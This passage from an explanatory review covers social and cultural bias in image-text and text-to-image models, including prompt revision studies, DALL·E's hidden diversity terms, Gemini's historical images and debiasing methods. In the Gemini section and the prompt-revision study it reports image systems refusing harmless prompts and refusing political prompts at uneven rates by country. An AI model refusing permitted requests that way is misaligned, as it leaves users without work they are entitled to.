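In the large model, LAION's data gave a gender gap around ten times as wide as OpenAI's. In the small model, which source gave the wider gap depends on the photographs. A larger LAION dataset widened the gender and racial gaps in three of four comparisons each. Model size mattered as much as the data source, so these figures don't establish that data matter most. The gaps are also unstable when a label is rare. The large LAION models labelled only about 3 percent of FairFace's faces criminal, or roughly 330 people across all the groups.

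Unflattering adjectives were far more common than crime labels. When Al Sahili and colleagues had the models choose between adjectives for warmth and coldness, the small OpenAI model chose a negative one for 62 percent of the FairFace portraits. No model gave crime labels to more than 13 percent of the portraits.

Larger comparisons, including the one by Ghate and colleagues, give firmer evidence that data matters. Sarridis and Kompatsiaris (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, examined 194 models. Model size correlated with accuracy on ImageNet (0.68), less with accuracy on a test with one misleading cue (0.48), and hardly at all with accuracy on a test with several (0.05). Curated datasets improved results by up to 25 percent over uncurated ones of similar size. However, the test with several cues used pictures of cars, so it measures reliance on context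 in general more than social stereotypes.

The size of the training dataset may still determine which stereotypes a model can learn. *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI* compared 43 CLIP models and found that only those trained on the largest dataset linked faces to invisible traits such as trustworthiness in the way people do.

### Tests of newer vision-language models

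In current vision-language models, stereotypes can enter through either the image encoder or the language model. To isolate the effect of a person's appearance, researchers change it and keep the rest of the picture as similar as possible. *Uncovering Bias in Large Vision-Language Models at Scale with Counterfactuals* (2024) applied this method to five open models and one commercial model. The paper counts a difference in output as bias when that difference leads to representational harm.

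Generating a new picture for each demographic group can also change the clothes or the room. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) avoids this by editing only the faces in real photographs. It used 480 images covering ten demographic groups, and the outputs of the five models tested still differed between groups. These differences can't be explained by the surroundings, which stayed the same.

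Unaltered news photographs allow a more realistic but less controlled test. *Bias in the Picture* (Narayanan, Khazaie and Raza, 2025) tested models on 1,343 pairs of such a photograph and a question about it. The risk of bias was especially high for gender and occupation. Models whose answers stayed closer to what the picture showed were not necessarily less biased, much as Equalizer's captions could be stereotyped even when they got the gender right.

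*BioPro* (2025) counts how many captions contain a gendered word for 3,410 COCO pictures in which the person's gender isn't apparent because they are partly hidden or seen from behind. It makes the same count on 10,780 pictures in which the gender is apparent, because otherwise a model could get a perfect result by calling everyone a person. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) points to a possible mechanism inside the models for the long-standing tendency to write "man" when the gender is unclear.

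Most of these tests score only a model's first answer to a fixed question. *DeepBias* (2026) argues that such tests can therefore miss biases specific to one model, and that their questions may leak into training data. A cautious first reply could also hide an assumption that a follow-up question would reveal.

There is less evidence on cultural knowledge. The tests above concern gender, race and occupation, and the mistaken Mexican restaurant came from an early captioner. Supporting more languages does not remove social bias. *Breaking Language Barriers or Reinforcing Bias* (2025) tested multilingual versions of CLIP in ten languages and found both better retrieval and more stereotyping.

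### Machine captions as training data

Recaptioning can carry these errors into image generators. *i1* (2026) describes an open text-to-image model trained on pictures that each had five captions written by Alibaba's Qwen3-VL. Using several captions per picture improved the results, especially when pictures were scarce. But because one model wrote all five, they may repeat the same assumption, whereas alt-text comes from millions of writers with different habits.

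Suppose that Burns and colleagues' ordinary captioner relabelled 100 photographs of women and 100 of men. At the error rates they measured, male words would appear in about 109 captions, 34 of them on pictures of women, and female words in only about 50. An image generator trained on the result would have about half as many captions about women as about men, although the pictures were evenly split. A current captioner would probably make far fewer mistakes, but any that remained would do most damage where the surroundings suggest the wrong gender, as with a woman on a motorcycle.

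A captioning model's omissions could be more damaging than its errors. A resident might write the alt-text "our street in Mexico City" for a picture of trees and parked cars. A captioning model works only from the pixels, so it would probably leave out the city, though it might still write "Mexican" for a picture of a mariachi band. After recaptioning, the country's name would appear mainly with its most recognisable motifs, and the generator would have fewer ordinary streets from which to learn what Mexico looks like. Words such as "lesbian" could likewise disappear from captions of couples at home but remain in captions of pictures with rainbow flags.

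Even preparing the pictures can affect who is described. The *i1* developers cropped each picture to its centre before captioning, so that captions wouldn't mention objects missing from the generator's training images. Darker-skinned people in COCO tend to appear further from the centre than lighter-skinned people, so cropping might remove them more often. The difference is small, and nobody has measured its effect on a generator.

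There is some evidence that machine captions carry social associations. For example, crime words were unevenly spread across the descriptions that Girrbach and colleagues generated for LAION-400M, although some of that may reflect the pictures themselves. Chen and colleagues found no consistent increase in bias when captioning models learned from generated pictures.

A direct test of how recaptioning affects stereotypes would be to train the same image generator twice on the same pictures, once with alt-text and once with machine captions, and compare counts of the people each version generates. None of the studies described here did this, so the effect remains a prediction.

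### What fuller captions could change

That prediction also gives some reason for hope, because a captioning model can include details that alt-text leaves out. If it mentioned gender for everyone or for no one, for example, markedness would no longer make pictures captioned "mechanic" more male than pictures of mechanics in general. Mentioning it for everyone would also help the generator link a man's appearance to the word "man" instead of "mechanic".

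This is plausible because, when Seshadri and colleagues used training captions as prompts, Stable Diffusion nearly always drew the gender the caption named. Describing both partners in every picture of a couple might similarly help with requests for two women or two men, for which one model often drew a man and a woman.

But most of the pictured mechanics would still be men. Better captions make it easier for users to ask for a woman, but they don't determine whom the model should draw when a user asks only for "a mechanic". They may even make that short prompt harder to handle, since it would differ from the long captions in the training data. Developers therefore often combine recaptioning with software that expands the user's prompt, as the *i1* team did, and that software has to select which details to add.

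## Rewritten prompts and added diversity

In many commercial systems, a language model rewrites the user's prompt before the image model receives it. This step, called prompt revision, adds detail, translates prompts from other languages and removes content the provider forbids. People who use a chat app or website usually don't see the new text, but developers can often retrieve it.

In *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026) sent Google's Imagen 4 the prompt "a couple". Before the prompt reached the image model, a language model rewrote it as a paragraph about a man in a light blue linen shirt embracing a woman in a white sundress on a beach at sunset. The revision specified the couple's sexes, clothes and hair, so someone auditing only the pictures could not tell which model had introduced these details.

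### Scores for markedness and flattening

To study the revisions separately, Urman and colleagues wrote 280 English prompts about everyday situations, such as "a living room", covering 14 subjects from housing to policing. They submitted each prompt once without a place and once for each of 31 combinations of a place and a language spoken there, translating the prompt and adding the place's name. Switzerland, for example, appears in German, French and Italian. The team sent the resulting 8,960 prompts, in 15 languages, to OpenAI's DALL·E 3 in January 2025, Imagen 4 in March 2026 and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 in April 2026.

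The first score applies the idea of markedness to places. A program turns each revised prompt into a vector, and the score measures how far the revision for place c is from the revision of the same prompt with no place:

$$M=1-\cos(e_0,e_c)$$

A score near 0 means that naming the place hardly changed the revision. A high score is not a fault in itself, since a living room in Egypt should differ from one in Finland.

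The second score measures flattening, the reduction of a culture to a few motifs whatever the subject. Urman and colleagues listed the words that the revisions added for each place, leaving out place names. They then identified distinctive words, which appear often for one place and rarely for others. The score averages two shares:

$$F=\frac{P+S}{2}$$

P is the share of the added vocabulary that is distinctive. S is the share of prompts whose revision adds at least one of the place's ten most distinctive words. If the revisions for a country add 400 different words, 80 of them distinctive, and 252 of the 280 revisions add at least one of the top ten, then P is 0.20, S is 0.90 and F is 0.55.

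### What the revisions added for each country

The United States had the lowest markedness in all three systems, between 0.21 and 0.31, followed by the United Kingdom at 0.24 to 0.35. Finland, with prompts in Finnish, had the highest, reaching 0.47 in DALL·E 3, and Middle Eastern and North African places were nearly as high. The comparison slightly favours English-speaking countries, because their prompts differed from the baseline only in naming a place, while the others also changed language. Language can't explain the whole order, however, since Germany had the third-lowest markedness.

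The ranking for flattening was different. All three Swiss versions scored above 0.48 in every system, and Finland with Swedish prompts scored 0.55 in GPT Image. The United States, Germany and Romania had the lowest average scores. In the Swiss and Nordic revisions, only 15 to 22 percent of the added vocabulary was distinctive, but the top ten words appeared in 77 to 96 percent of the prompts.

The top of this ranking depends on how the researchers combined the two shares. They regard a place as flattened only if both shares are high, and say they chose the ordinary average to penalise an imbalance between them. A geometric mean, the square root of P × S, would do that better. It gives the country in the example above 0.42, below the 0.45 of a country where both shares are 0.45, whereas the ordinary average ranks the example country higher.

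The words themselves are clearer evidence. The table gives the five most distinctive ones in each system.

| Place (language) | DALL·E 3 | GPT Image 1.5 | Imagen 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt (Arabic) | pyramid, palm, sphinx, desert, galabeya | pyramid, palm, Arab, desert, mosque | pyramid, koshary, palm, feluccas, galabeyas |
| Finland (Finnish) | winter, snow, lake, northern, pine | Nordic, snowy, winter, snow, pine | pine, Nordic, snow, birch, lake |
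| Switzerland (German) | Alps, chalet, alpine, snow, lake | Alps, alpine, mountain, snow, chalet | Alps, chalet, snow, alpine, valley |
| Mexico (Spanish) | cactus, mariachi, sombrero, papel, picado | picado, papel, talavera, mural, tacos | picado, papel, mariachi, colonial, talavera |
| United States (English) | skyscraper, suburban, eagle, lawn, picket | suburban, porch, autumn, overhead, candid | cab, suburban, brownstone, skyscraper, oak |

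Urman and colleagues conclude that the revised prompts conflate modern Egypt with the age of the pharaohs. This fits DALL·E 3 and GPT Image better than Imagen, whose revisions also mention koshary (a popular dish), feluccas (river boats) and galabeyas (everyday robes).

The revisions added snow to prompts about the Finnish winter, where it is a fair detail, but also to prompts about advertising, politics and family life. GPT Image put "a lawyer in Finland" in front of snow-dusted buildings with a hint of the Finnish flag. DALL·E 3 put "an opposition politician in Australia" in front of the Sydney Opera House, with a koala in the foreground.

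DALL·E 3 also refused political prompts unevenly. Even after 25 attempts at each prompt, it produced no picture for 72 percent of prompts about mainland China, 66 percent about Taiwan and 50 percent about Russia. The rate was below 17 percent for English-speaking places. Imagen refused no prompts, and GPT Image's refusals were not strongly skewed by place.

### Testing whether revisions cause stereotyped pictures

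A stereotyped revision matters only if it changes the picture. In the three commercial systems, places with more marked revisions tended to have more distinctive pictures, but the image models might have produced equally distinctive pictures from the original prompts. Urman and colleagues therefore tested two open models that don't revise prompts, FLUX.2 and a fast version of SDXL. They gave each model the original prompts and GPT Image's revisions of them, for the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and India. A vision-language model described the pictures, and the team compared the descriptions.

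The table shows the percentage of descriptions of FLUX.2's pictures that contained certain words.

| Place | Word in the description | Original prompts | Revised prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | jack (as in Union Jack) | 11.7 | 39.8 |
| United Kingdom | rain | 0.0 | 8.8 |
| Australia | desert | 0.0 | 14.3 |
| India | kurta (a long shirt) | 7.8 | 16.7 |
| United States | suburban | 1.8 | 12.9 |

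In seven of the eight combinations of model and country, the descriptions were further from those of pictures with no named place when the prompts were revised. The flattening score rose in all eight, most for the United Kingdom, by 52 percent with FLUX.2 and 34 percent with SDXL. Some scores are above 1, which is impossible for an average of two shares, so the researchers probably added the shares rather than averaging them. That would not affect the percentage changes.

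India was the exception. Revision hardly moved SDXL's pictures of India further from the baseline, and the flattening score rose by only 4 percent. The image models already included motifs such as bindis and dhotis when given the original prompts, and the revisions added marigolds, the Taj Mahal and rangoli, which are patterns drawn on the ground. Removing prompt revision would therefore leave much of the stereotyping of India in place.

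The experiment shows that revisions can cause stereotyped pictures, but it covers only four English-speaking contexts and one reviser, the small model GPT-5.4 nano. In a further test on Switzerland, revision added words such as "lederhosen" and "fondue" to the descriptions. Changing only the language of the prompt added less typical words, such as "billboard" and "stovetop". The researchers did not repeat the test for Egypt, Mexico or Finland.

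These results also show a limit to what better image data can achieve. The reviser works on text, so its motifs probably come from its own training text or from the provider's instructions. Even if a developer balanced every image-text pair, the reviser could still add a koala to the prompt.

### Hidden instructions in open models

Many open image models now use a language model to encode the prompt. They also use a system prompt, which is a fixed set of instructions that the developer places before the user's words. In *Aligned but Stereotypical?*, Park, An and colleagues (2025) compared four such models with four that use older text encoders. The models with language models produced more skewed pictures of people on average, and Qwen-Image was the most skewed. The two groups also differ in training data and design, so the comparison can't show that the language models caused the difference.

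Naming one attribute could strengthen the skew in others. "A female civil engineer", for example, often produced white women with blonde hair.

Park and colleagues removed the system prompt to isolate the effect of its instructions. The encoded prompts then had weaker associations with gender, and fewer of the words decoded from them were gendered. But removing the system prompt hardly made Qwen-Image's pictures more varied. Their average similarity to one another was 0.911 with it and 0.908 without it. The instructions evidently influence how the model encodes a prompt, but they can't be the main reason its pictures look alike.

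### Race and gender words in DALL·E prompts

Developers have also rewritten prompts to reduce bias. In July 2022, OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* announced a technique for prompts such as "firefighter" that describe a person without giving a race or gender. According to OpenAI, users were 12 times more likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds with the technique than without it. OpenAI did not give the earlier rate, so the increase could have been from 1 to 12 percent or from 8 to 96 percent.

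OpenAI also did not explain how the technique worked, but users soon found out. New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female'* (2022) reports that Richard Zhang of Adobe Research entered the unfinished prompt "a person holding a sign that says". DALL·E 2 drew a Black woman with a sign that read "BLACK", apparently because the system had added the word to the end of the prompt. A spokesperson confirmed that the system added a race and gender to underspecified prompts, "with weights based on the world's population".

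The technique introduced another reference distribution, the world population. Its demographics are a poor guide to who works as a firefighter in any one country, but using them means the developer doesn't have to choose a country.

Critics objected to both the secrecy and the method. Mhairi Aitken of the Alan Turing Institute told New Scientist that the lack of transparency made it hard for the public to judge such models. Sandra Wachter of the University of Oxford called the change "a sticking plaster". The Daily Beast's *Image generators like DALL-E are mimicking our worst biases* argued that it left the root cause, the training data, untouched. That is true, but the change still helps a user who wants varied pictures of firefighters. Its practical weakness is that the system adds words at random, without regard to the rest of the prompt.

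For DALL·E 3, OpenAI gave the task to ChatGPT, which can take the rest of the prompt into account. In early tests, the people in the pictures were mostly white, young and female, so OpenAI instructed ChatGPT to describe people more diversely. Early versions overdid this, for example by adding a Filipino man and a freckled white woman to a scene of tiny potato kings in a palace. In another test, adding "Japanese" to a description of an old man reading in a park also changed the scenery behind him.

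OpenAI scored several versions on how well the rewritten prompts met its goals. New instructions alone raised the score from 60.8 to 64.0, and a second rewrite by another language model raised it as high as 77.1. OpenAI released the version that scored 64.0 because the second step added delay and complexity.

### Gemini's historical pictures

In early February 2024, Google added the ability to generate pictures of people to its Gemini app. Later that month, users shared Gemini's pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings and complained that it seemed to refuse requests for pictures of white people, according to Gizmodo's *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024). Google suspended the feature on 22 February.

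The next day, Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, explained the errors in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024). He wrote that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because someone who asks for football players may not want them all to be of one ethnicity. But the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", and over time the model also became too cautious and refused harmless prompts. He added that Google had not wanted Gemini to refuse to create pictures of any group. Raghavan does not say whether the tuning involved rewriting prompts, so Gemini is a clear case of overcorrection but not necessarily of prompt revision.

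Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff in a note that some responses had "shown bias" and that this was "completely unacceptable" (Michigan Public, 2024).

Outsiders interpreted the episode differently. Maginative's *Google Apologizes and Explains What Went Wrong with Gemini's Embarassing Image Generation* reports that some critics accused Google's culture of a "pro-diversity bias", while others saw a good-faith but imperfect attempt to show variety. Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'* said the pictures often downplayed or left out white people. An Android Central column, *Gemini’s fiasco proves AI is moving too fast for Google*, blamed "over-tuning for inclusivity and diversity" and pointed out that Google exists to make money and that controversy doesn't help it do so.

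The historical pictures cannot settle the question of motive, because any instruction to vary people's ethnicity that ignores the date and place will produce Black Vikings, whatever its purpose. The refusals are harder to explain as a clumsy attempt at variety. Growing caution could explain them, but not why requests for white people would be refused more often than others, if they were. Raghavan's post gives no refusal rates that would show whether this happened.

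However, the complaint that Google imposed a view doesn't depend on its motive, because the company had chosen what kinds of people users would see when they didn't specify. Leaving the model uncorrected would also have been a choice, and audits of other models suggest that it would often have meant showing mostly white people. Raghavan's standard is a reasonable answer to both sides. Under it, "someone walking a dog" should produce a range of people, and "a white veterinarian with a dog" should produce exactly the person requested. It is difficult to build a system that can distinguish between these two kinds of prompt.

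### Measuring overcorrection

In *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) measured how much such corrections reduce accuracy. They compiled 756 groups of people from historical events and took each group's racial or gender make-up from Wikipedia. They then asked DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2 to draw the groups, with and without an instruction to show diversity. A face classifier recorded which of seven racial groups appeared.

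With plain prompts, DALL·E 3 correctly included or left out a racial group 64.9 percent of the time. Two diversity instructions each lowered this to between 56 and 57 percent. When a language model first looked up the history and added the facts to the prompt, accuracy rose to between 68 and 70 percent.

The plain prompts therefore already produced many errors. The classifier may have made some of them, and DALL·E 3's own prompt revision may have caused others. The gender results are less reliable because the paper prints identical figures for both models under one of the instructions.

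Wan and colleagues tested only historical subjects, where too much variety is the main risk. Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overcorrection*, also looked for too little. Their benchmark, DivBench, has 20 subjects that could be anyone, such as "farmer", 20 with a fixed gender, such as "pope", and 20 with a fixed race, such as "Maasai person". It uses two measures:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\text{correct groups shown}}{\text{all groups shown}},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{\text{correct groups shown}}{\text{groups that should appear}}$$

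A model that draws both male and female popes has a precision of 1/2 for gender and a recall of 1. A model that draws only male farmers has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/2.

Of the nine models tested, only Adobe's Firefly clearly tended to overcorrect. The others, including DALL·E 3, Imagen 3 and several versions of Stable Diffusion, mostly showed too little variety. Firefly still had the best combined score, but that score gives both errors equal weight, and some users would probably disagree with that. A history teacher, for example, would probably object more to an image of a female pope than to a set of images showing only male farmers. The benchmark is also small, and some of its categories are doubtful, since it lists "olympic medal winner" among the subjects with a fixed race.

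Friedrich and colleagues then tried three corrections on Stable Diffusion 3.5. Steering the pictures towards random genders and races increased variety but also changed the popes. The most successful correction used a language model to identify which genders and races suited the subject, then add a choice from them to the prompt. This method had higher precision and recall than Firefly.

Park and colleagues' method, FairPro, also adapts to the prompt. A language model checks each prompt for likely stereotypes and writes new instructions that keep what the user specified and vary the rest. FairPro reduced the skew at every level of prompt detail, while Qwen-Image's score for following prompts fell only from 0.877 to 0.874. Neither method required changing the image model's data or weights. Prompt revision can therefore add or remove stereotypes, depending largely on the instructions.

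### What providers document

Providers now describe prompt revision openly, though mostly to developers. OpenAI's *Image generation* guide says that a language model "will automatically revise your prompt for improved performance" and shows where to find the revised prompt. Microsoft's *Prompt transformation* lists more diverse images as one aim of revision. Microsoft's customers could not turn off revision for DALL·E 3, which the company retired in March 2026.

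Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter* explains how developers can turn prompt revision off, but the system returns the rewritten text only for prompts of fewer than 30 words. Revision is on by default for the version of Imagen 4 that Urman and colleagues tested. Researchers could therefore compare the same commercial model with and without revision, which would be more direct than giving one company's revised prompts to another company's model.

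None of these three guides publishes the instructions that the language model follows, so outsiders can read only the revisions. Outsiders can also lose access to the revisions. Urman and colleagues had planned to include xAI's system, but it stopped returning the revised text around March 2026. In its *Image generation* guide, xAI directs developers who already have an exact prompt to a separate service.

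OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a thinking mode that can search the web and reason about a basic prompt before producing the image. If a stereotype enters during that reasoning, an auditor who compares only the original and revised prompts may not be able to tell where it came from.

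## Correcting the data and the model

Prompt revision leaves the image model unchanged, so the old defaults return whenever the rewriting misses a case. Other remedies change the training data, the model's weights or the way it generates each image. All of them require the developer to choose a target, such as what share of pictured doctors should be women.

### Balancing the training data

OpenAI's reweighting for DALL·E 2 restored the gender balance that its filters had disturbed. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues aimed for a balance that the raw web data never had. Their method gives each image-text pair a weight q between 0 and 1 and keeps the pair with that probability. In the simplest case, where every picture shows one man or one woman, the weights have to satisfy

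$$E[q(s-\pi)]\approx 0,\qquad E[q(s-\pi)y]\approx 0$$

Here E is the average over the dataset, s is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man, π is the target share of women, and y is 1 if the pair concerns a particular occupation and 0 otherwise. The first condition brings the share of women in the whole dataset to the target, and the second does the same within the occupation. If 70 of 100 pictured doctors are men and the target is half, the method could keep all 30 women and 30 of the men.

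Balancing discarded only about 10 percent of the pairs, but it reduced the number of pictures that show people. The resulting models were better at classifying pictures on tests such as ImageNet, which contain few people, but worse at matching pictures with captions in COCO, where more than 40 percent of the pictures show people.

That loss disappeared when the researchers used a newer type of model and first removed pairs whose image and text matched poorly. To measure the remaining bias, they showed this model one picture of a man and one of a woman and asked which person had a given job. For the most biased occupation, balancing reduced the gap between the genders from 38.8 to 29.9 percentage points on one set of face photographs. At 29.9 points, the model still picks the same gender 65 percent of the time. Balancing therefore causes little loss but leaves much of the association in place,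 at least in models that match images to text. The researchers did not test balancing on an image generator.

### Small collections made by the people depicted

Reweighting can't supply pictures that a dataset lacks, and training on worldwide data from the start takes billions of image-text pairs. In *SCoFT*, Liu, Schaldenbrand and colleagues (2024) tried to correct an already trained model with fewer than 200 pictures per country. For each of China, Korea, India, Mexico and Nigeria, they recruited at least five people who had lived there for at least five years. Each contributed 20 to 30 captioned pictures, either their own photographs or links from Google searches. The pictures covered traditional and modern life in nine categories, such as food, clothing and architecture.

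A model fine-tuned on so few pictures may simply memorise them, so the researchers added a penalty that discourages this. They also used Stable Diffusion's own stereotypes as counterexamples. For each contributed picture x⁺, the original model drew a version x⁻ with the same layout. Training then reduced

$$\max\bigl(0,\;d(\hat{x},x^{+})-\lambda\,d(\hat{x},x^{-})+m\bigr)$$

where x̂ is the new model's picture, d measures how different two pictures look, λ sets how much the counterexample counts, and m is a margin. The loss reaches zero once the new picture is sufficiently closer to the contributed one than to the stereotyped one.

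Fifty-one people from the five countries ranked pictures from four versions of the model, with 1 as the best rank. The original Stable Diffusion had an average rank of 3.07 for offensiveness and 2.98 for stereotyping, compared with 1.78 and 1.91 for the full method. Unlike the other participants, those from India preferred the version without counterexamples. Training took about two and a half hours per country on one graphics processor. The CLIP score fell slightly even though people thought the new pictures matched their descriptions better, which is further evidence that CLIP measures cultural accuracy poorly.

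Because the survey compared pictures one prompt at a time, it can't show whether fine-tuning made the pictures of a country more varied or replaced outsiders' archetypes with those of a few contributors.

### Fine-tuning towards a target share

Shen, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness*, trained a model on its own output. The model generates a batch of pictures, and a classifier estimates the gender, race or age of each face. The method then finds the smallest total change that would bring the batch to the target proportions. If eight of ten doctors look male and the target is half, it selects the three of those eight that the classifier rates as least clearly male. Training adjusts the model so that the same starting noise produces women instead, while further penalties keep the rest of each picture similar and the faces realistic.

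The target can be any distribution. In one test, the researchers aimed for 75 percent young and 25 percent old people while also balancing gender and race. They report markedly less bias for occupations, and found that training just five extra vectors placed before the prompt removed much of the gender bias.

However, the method depends on its classifier. If the classifier recognises women by long hair and make-up, the model can meet the target by generating more people with these features, and women without them may remain rare.

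### Steering each picture as the model draws it

*Fair Diffusion* (Friedrich, Brack and colleagues, 2023) steers the model as it generates an image, without changing its weights. When a prompt contains a listed word such as "firefighter", the system adds a second form of guidance. Half the time, at random, this pushes the image towards "female person" and away from "male person", and otherwise it does the reverse. The composition usually stays much the same.

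The researchers tested Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 150 occupations and counted a share of women between 46 and 54 percent as fair. They grouped the occupations by whether they leaned male or female. With steering, the median of each group fell within the fair range, though some individual occupations did not. "Dishwasher" was difficult because the model often associated the word with the appliance. Instructions to draw non-binary people gave unreliable results.

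Steering works on the output, so a developer doesn't need to know where a bias came from. This helps because the same study found no consistent relationship between the data and the pictures. Stable Diffusion exaggerated LAION-5B's gender skew for 56 percent of the occupations, reproduced it for 22 percent and reduced it for 22 percent. But Smith and colleagues point out that steering methods make generation considerably slower because they add calculations to every denoising step.

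Choosing at random also produces a balanced mix only across many pictures. Someone who asks for four firefighters will get four of the same gender about one time in eight.

### Cultural vectors

Steering needs an attribute that a few words can describe, which is hard for something like a Nigerian family dinner. Malakouti, Ghadiyaram and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cultural Vectors for Cross-Cultural Generation*, instead store what a model learns about a country as a change to its weights. They fine-tune Stable Diffusion 1.5 on pictures of country c and subtract the original weights θ₀ from the new ones. They then add back an adjustable share α of the difference:

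$$\tau_c=\theta_c-\theta_0,\qquad \hat{\theta}_c=\theta_0+\alpha\,\tau_c$$

At α = 0 the model is unchanged, and at α = 1 it is fully fine-tuned. The researchers found that 0.7 worked best, while higher values exaggerated the culture and added irrelevant objects.

They tested the method on everyday activities in 16 countries. GPT-4o rated the pictures from 1 to 5 for cultural fit, exaggeration and invented detail, and the overall score combines the three. The table separates activities that appeared in the fine-tuning data from those that did not. Higher is better for the overall score but worse for exaggeration.

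| Model | Overall, seen activities | Exaggeration, seen activities | Overall, new activities | Exaggeration, new activities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.75 | 2.28 | 3.69 | 2.35 |
| Fully fine-tuned on AI-generated pictures | 4.28 | 2.39 | 3.65 | 2.78 |
| Vector from AI-generated pictures | 4.46 | 2.00 | 3.82 | 2.44 |
| Vector from real photographs | 4.13 | 1.94 | 3.68 | 2.42 |

The best vector improved the overall score by 0.71 for activities used in training but by only 0.13 for new ones, where exaggeration rose slightly. The model seems to have learned mostly about particular activities rather than gained a general understanding of a country.

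Annotators from the countries concerned also preferred vectors from AI-generated pictures to vectors from real photographs in 62.1 percent of comparisons. Using generated pictures would help developers who have few photographs of a country, but these pictures came from commercial models that have archetypes of their own.

Adding several countries' vectors together weakened each one. For a country with no pictures, the researchers combined the vectors of 15 others, giving more weight to those with similar written descriptions of dress, objects and activities. On average, annotators from 11 countries ranked the results above the original model's. The method still bases one country's pictures on other countries' customs, so it could add to the merging of neighbouring cultures that Kazakh evaluators had noticed.

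### Scorers trained on a community's preferences

Developers also need a way to recognise a good picture. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), researchers from Microsoft, Canva and two universities worked with two disability organisations in Kenya, one for blind and low-vision people and one for people of short stature, and with a third in the United States for people with dwarfism.

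Each organisation had collected 400 photographs that showed how its members wanted to appear. The researchers turned 100 of the accompanying descriptions into prompts and gave each one to three image generators. They removed the most offensive results, and one designated leader from each organisation rated the remaining 300 or so pictures from 1 to 5. The researchers then fine-tuned a small vision-language model to predict that leader's ratings.

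The leaders gave one overall rating because they found it hard to separate representation from image quality. The leader of the blind organisation would rate a picture highly if it showed a student with both hands on a braille device in a Kenyan classroom alongside sighted classmates, even if the device looked slightly wrong.

The researchers tested the scorers on new prompts, such as "A blind person cooking", and used Kendall's τ to measure how closely a scorer agreed with the leader. This statistic compares how two judges order each pair of pictures. A value of 1 means they always agree, and 0 means their orderings are unrelated. Ignoring ties, 0.50 means the scorer orders 75 percent of pairs as the leader does.

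| Scoring method | Blind, Kenya | Short stature, Kenya | Dwarfism, United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| HPSv2 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| LLaVAScore | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| Same model without community training | −0.05 | −0.06 | 0.00 |
| Community scorer | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

The community scorers clearly beat the untrained model. Their lead over LLaVAScore, which uses a vision-language model to rate how well a picture fits its prompt, could be due to chance. For blindness, part of the difficulty was that the ratings were inconsistent. When the leader rated some pictures again six months later, the two sets of ratings agreed only moderately, partly because the leader had become stricter.

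When used as filters, the scorers let through 20 to 50 percent of the pictures that the leaders had rated as bad and 69 to 90 percent of the good ones. The untrained model let through at least 95 percent of both. The scorers therefore rejected up to 31 percent of the good pictures. If those pictures tend to show unusual settings, filtering would make the output less varied. The study did not measure variety.

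### Why a correction may not spread

Meeting a target for one attribute does not ensure balance in the others or in how they combine. If the targets for 100 pictures of doctors are 50 men and 50 women, and 50 white and 50 Black doctors, a set in which every man is white and every woman is Black meets both. Setting a target for every combination soon becomes impractical. Two genders, seven racial groups and two age bands make 28 combinations, so 100 pictures would provide fewer than four of each on average.

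A correction can also introduce new associations. In Park and colleagues' tests, naming a gender could strengthen the skew in ethnicity, so a system that steers towards "female" might make pictured engineers less racially varied. Corrections can also interfere with each other, as they did when Alabdulmohsin and colleagues balanced occupations and related objects together. Equal numbers don't guarantee equal treatment, since half the pictured doctors could be women but all the women could be taking notes while a man examines the patient.

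A correction that works for the word "doctor" may fail with other wording. A lookup table that lists "doctor" will miss "someone in a white coat listening to a child's heartbeat". Stable Diffusion 3 drew some women as doctors, but none when the prompt said "Iranian doctor". Fine-tuning may generalise better than a list. Shen and colleagues report that their fine-tuning worked for styles and settings absent from the training prompts, and they criticise an earlier method that was trained on one occupation and tested on two others. Smith and colleagues call for benchmarks that measure bias, image quality, fidelity to the prompt, performance on unseen concepts and side effects together, since a correction can improve one of these and damage another.

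### Who the pictures should show

Most of these methods can be used with any target, and their developers often decline to choose one. *FairGen* (2025), which describes a method for steering images towards a specified distribution, treats the definition of a fair distribution as out of scope. Smith and colleagues found that researchers mostly don't justify the targets they use. There are four main candidates for the target.

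The case for mirroring the world is that people learn from pictures. Someone who sees hundreds of generated pilots may form a belief about who flies planes, and that belief should be true. Using accurate proportions also keeps the developer from imposing a view of how society ought to look. But the proportions in the world are partly the result of discrimination. Guilbeault and colleagues found that pictures affect people's beliefs, so pictures that accurately reflect an imbalance may help preserve it.

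Supporters of equal shares can reply that someone who prompts a model for "a pilot" wants one example rather than a representative sample. Being male is not part of the word's meaning, and without evidence about the person's gender there is no reason to favor one. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues appeal to this principle of indifference for pictures that contain no clue to gender. Friedrich and colleagues add that varied pictures could encourage young people to consider jobs in which their gender is rare. But the word "pilot" is itself evidence, because most pilots are men. Equal shares can also hide a real injustice, since a reader who sees only boardrooms with as many women as men may conclude that no problem remains.

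Following the depicted community has a different justification. Its members bear the consequences of a bad picture, and they notice errors that outsiders miss, such as a braille device that nobody is touching. But the pictures they prefer may not show what is typical. The Kenyan organisation for blind people wanted pictures of students and professionals to counter the belief that educating blind children is pointless. That is a good aim for a campaign, but an image generator that followed it everywhere would rarely show blind people who have no job or equipment. Following the community also doesn't help with a prompt such as "a pilot", which names no community.

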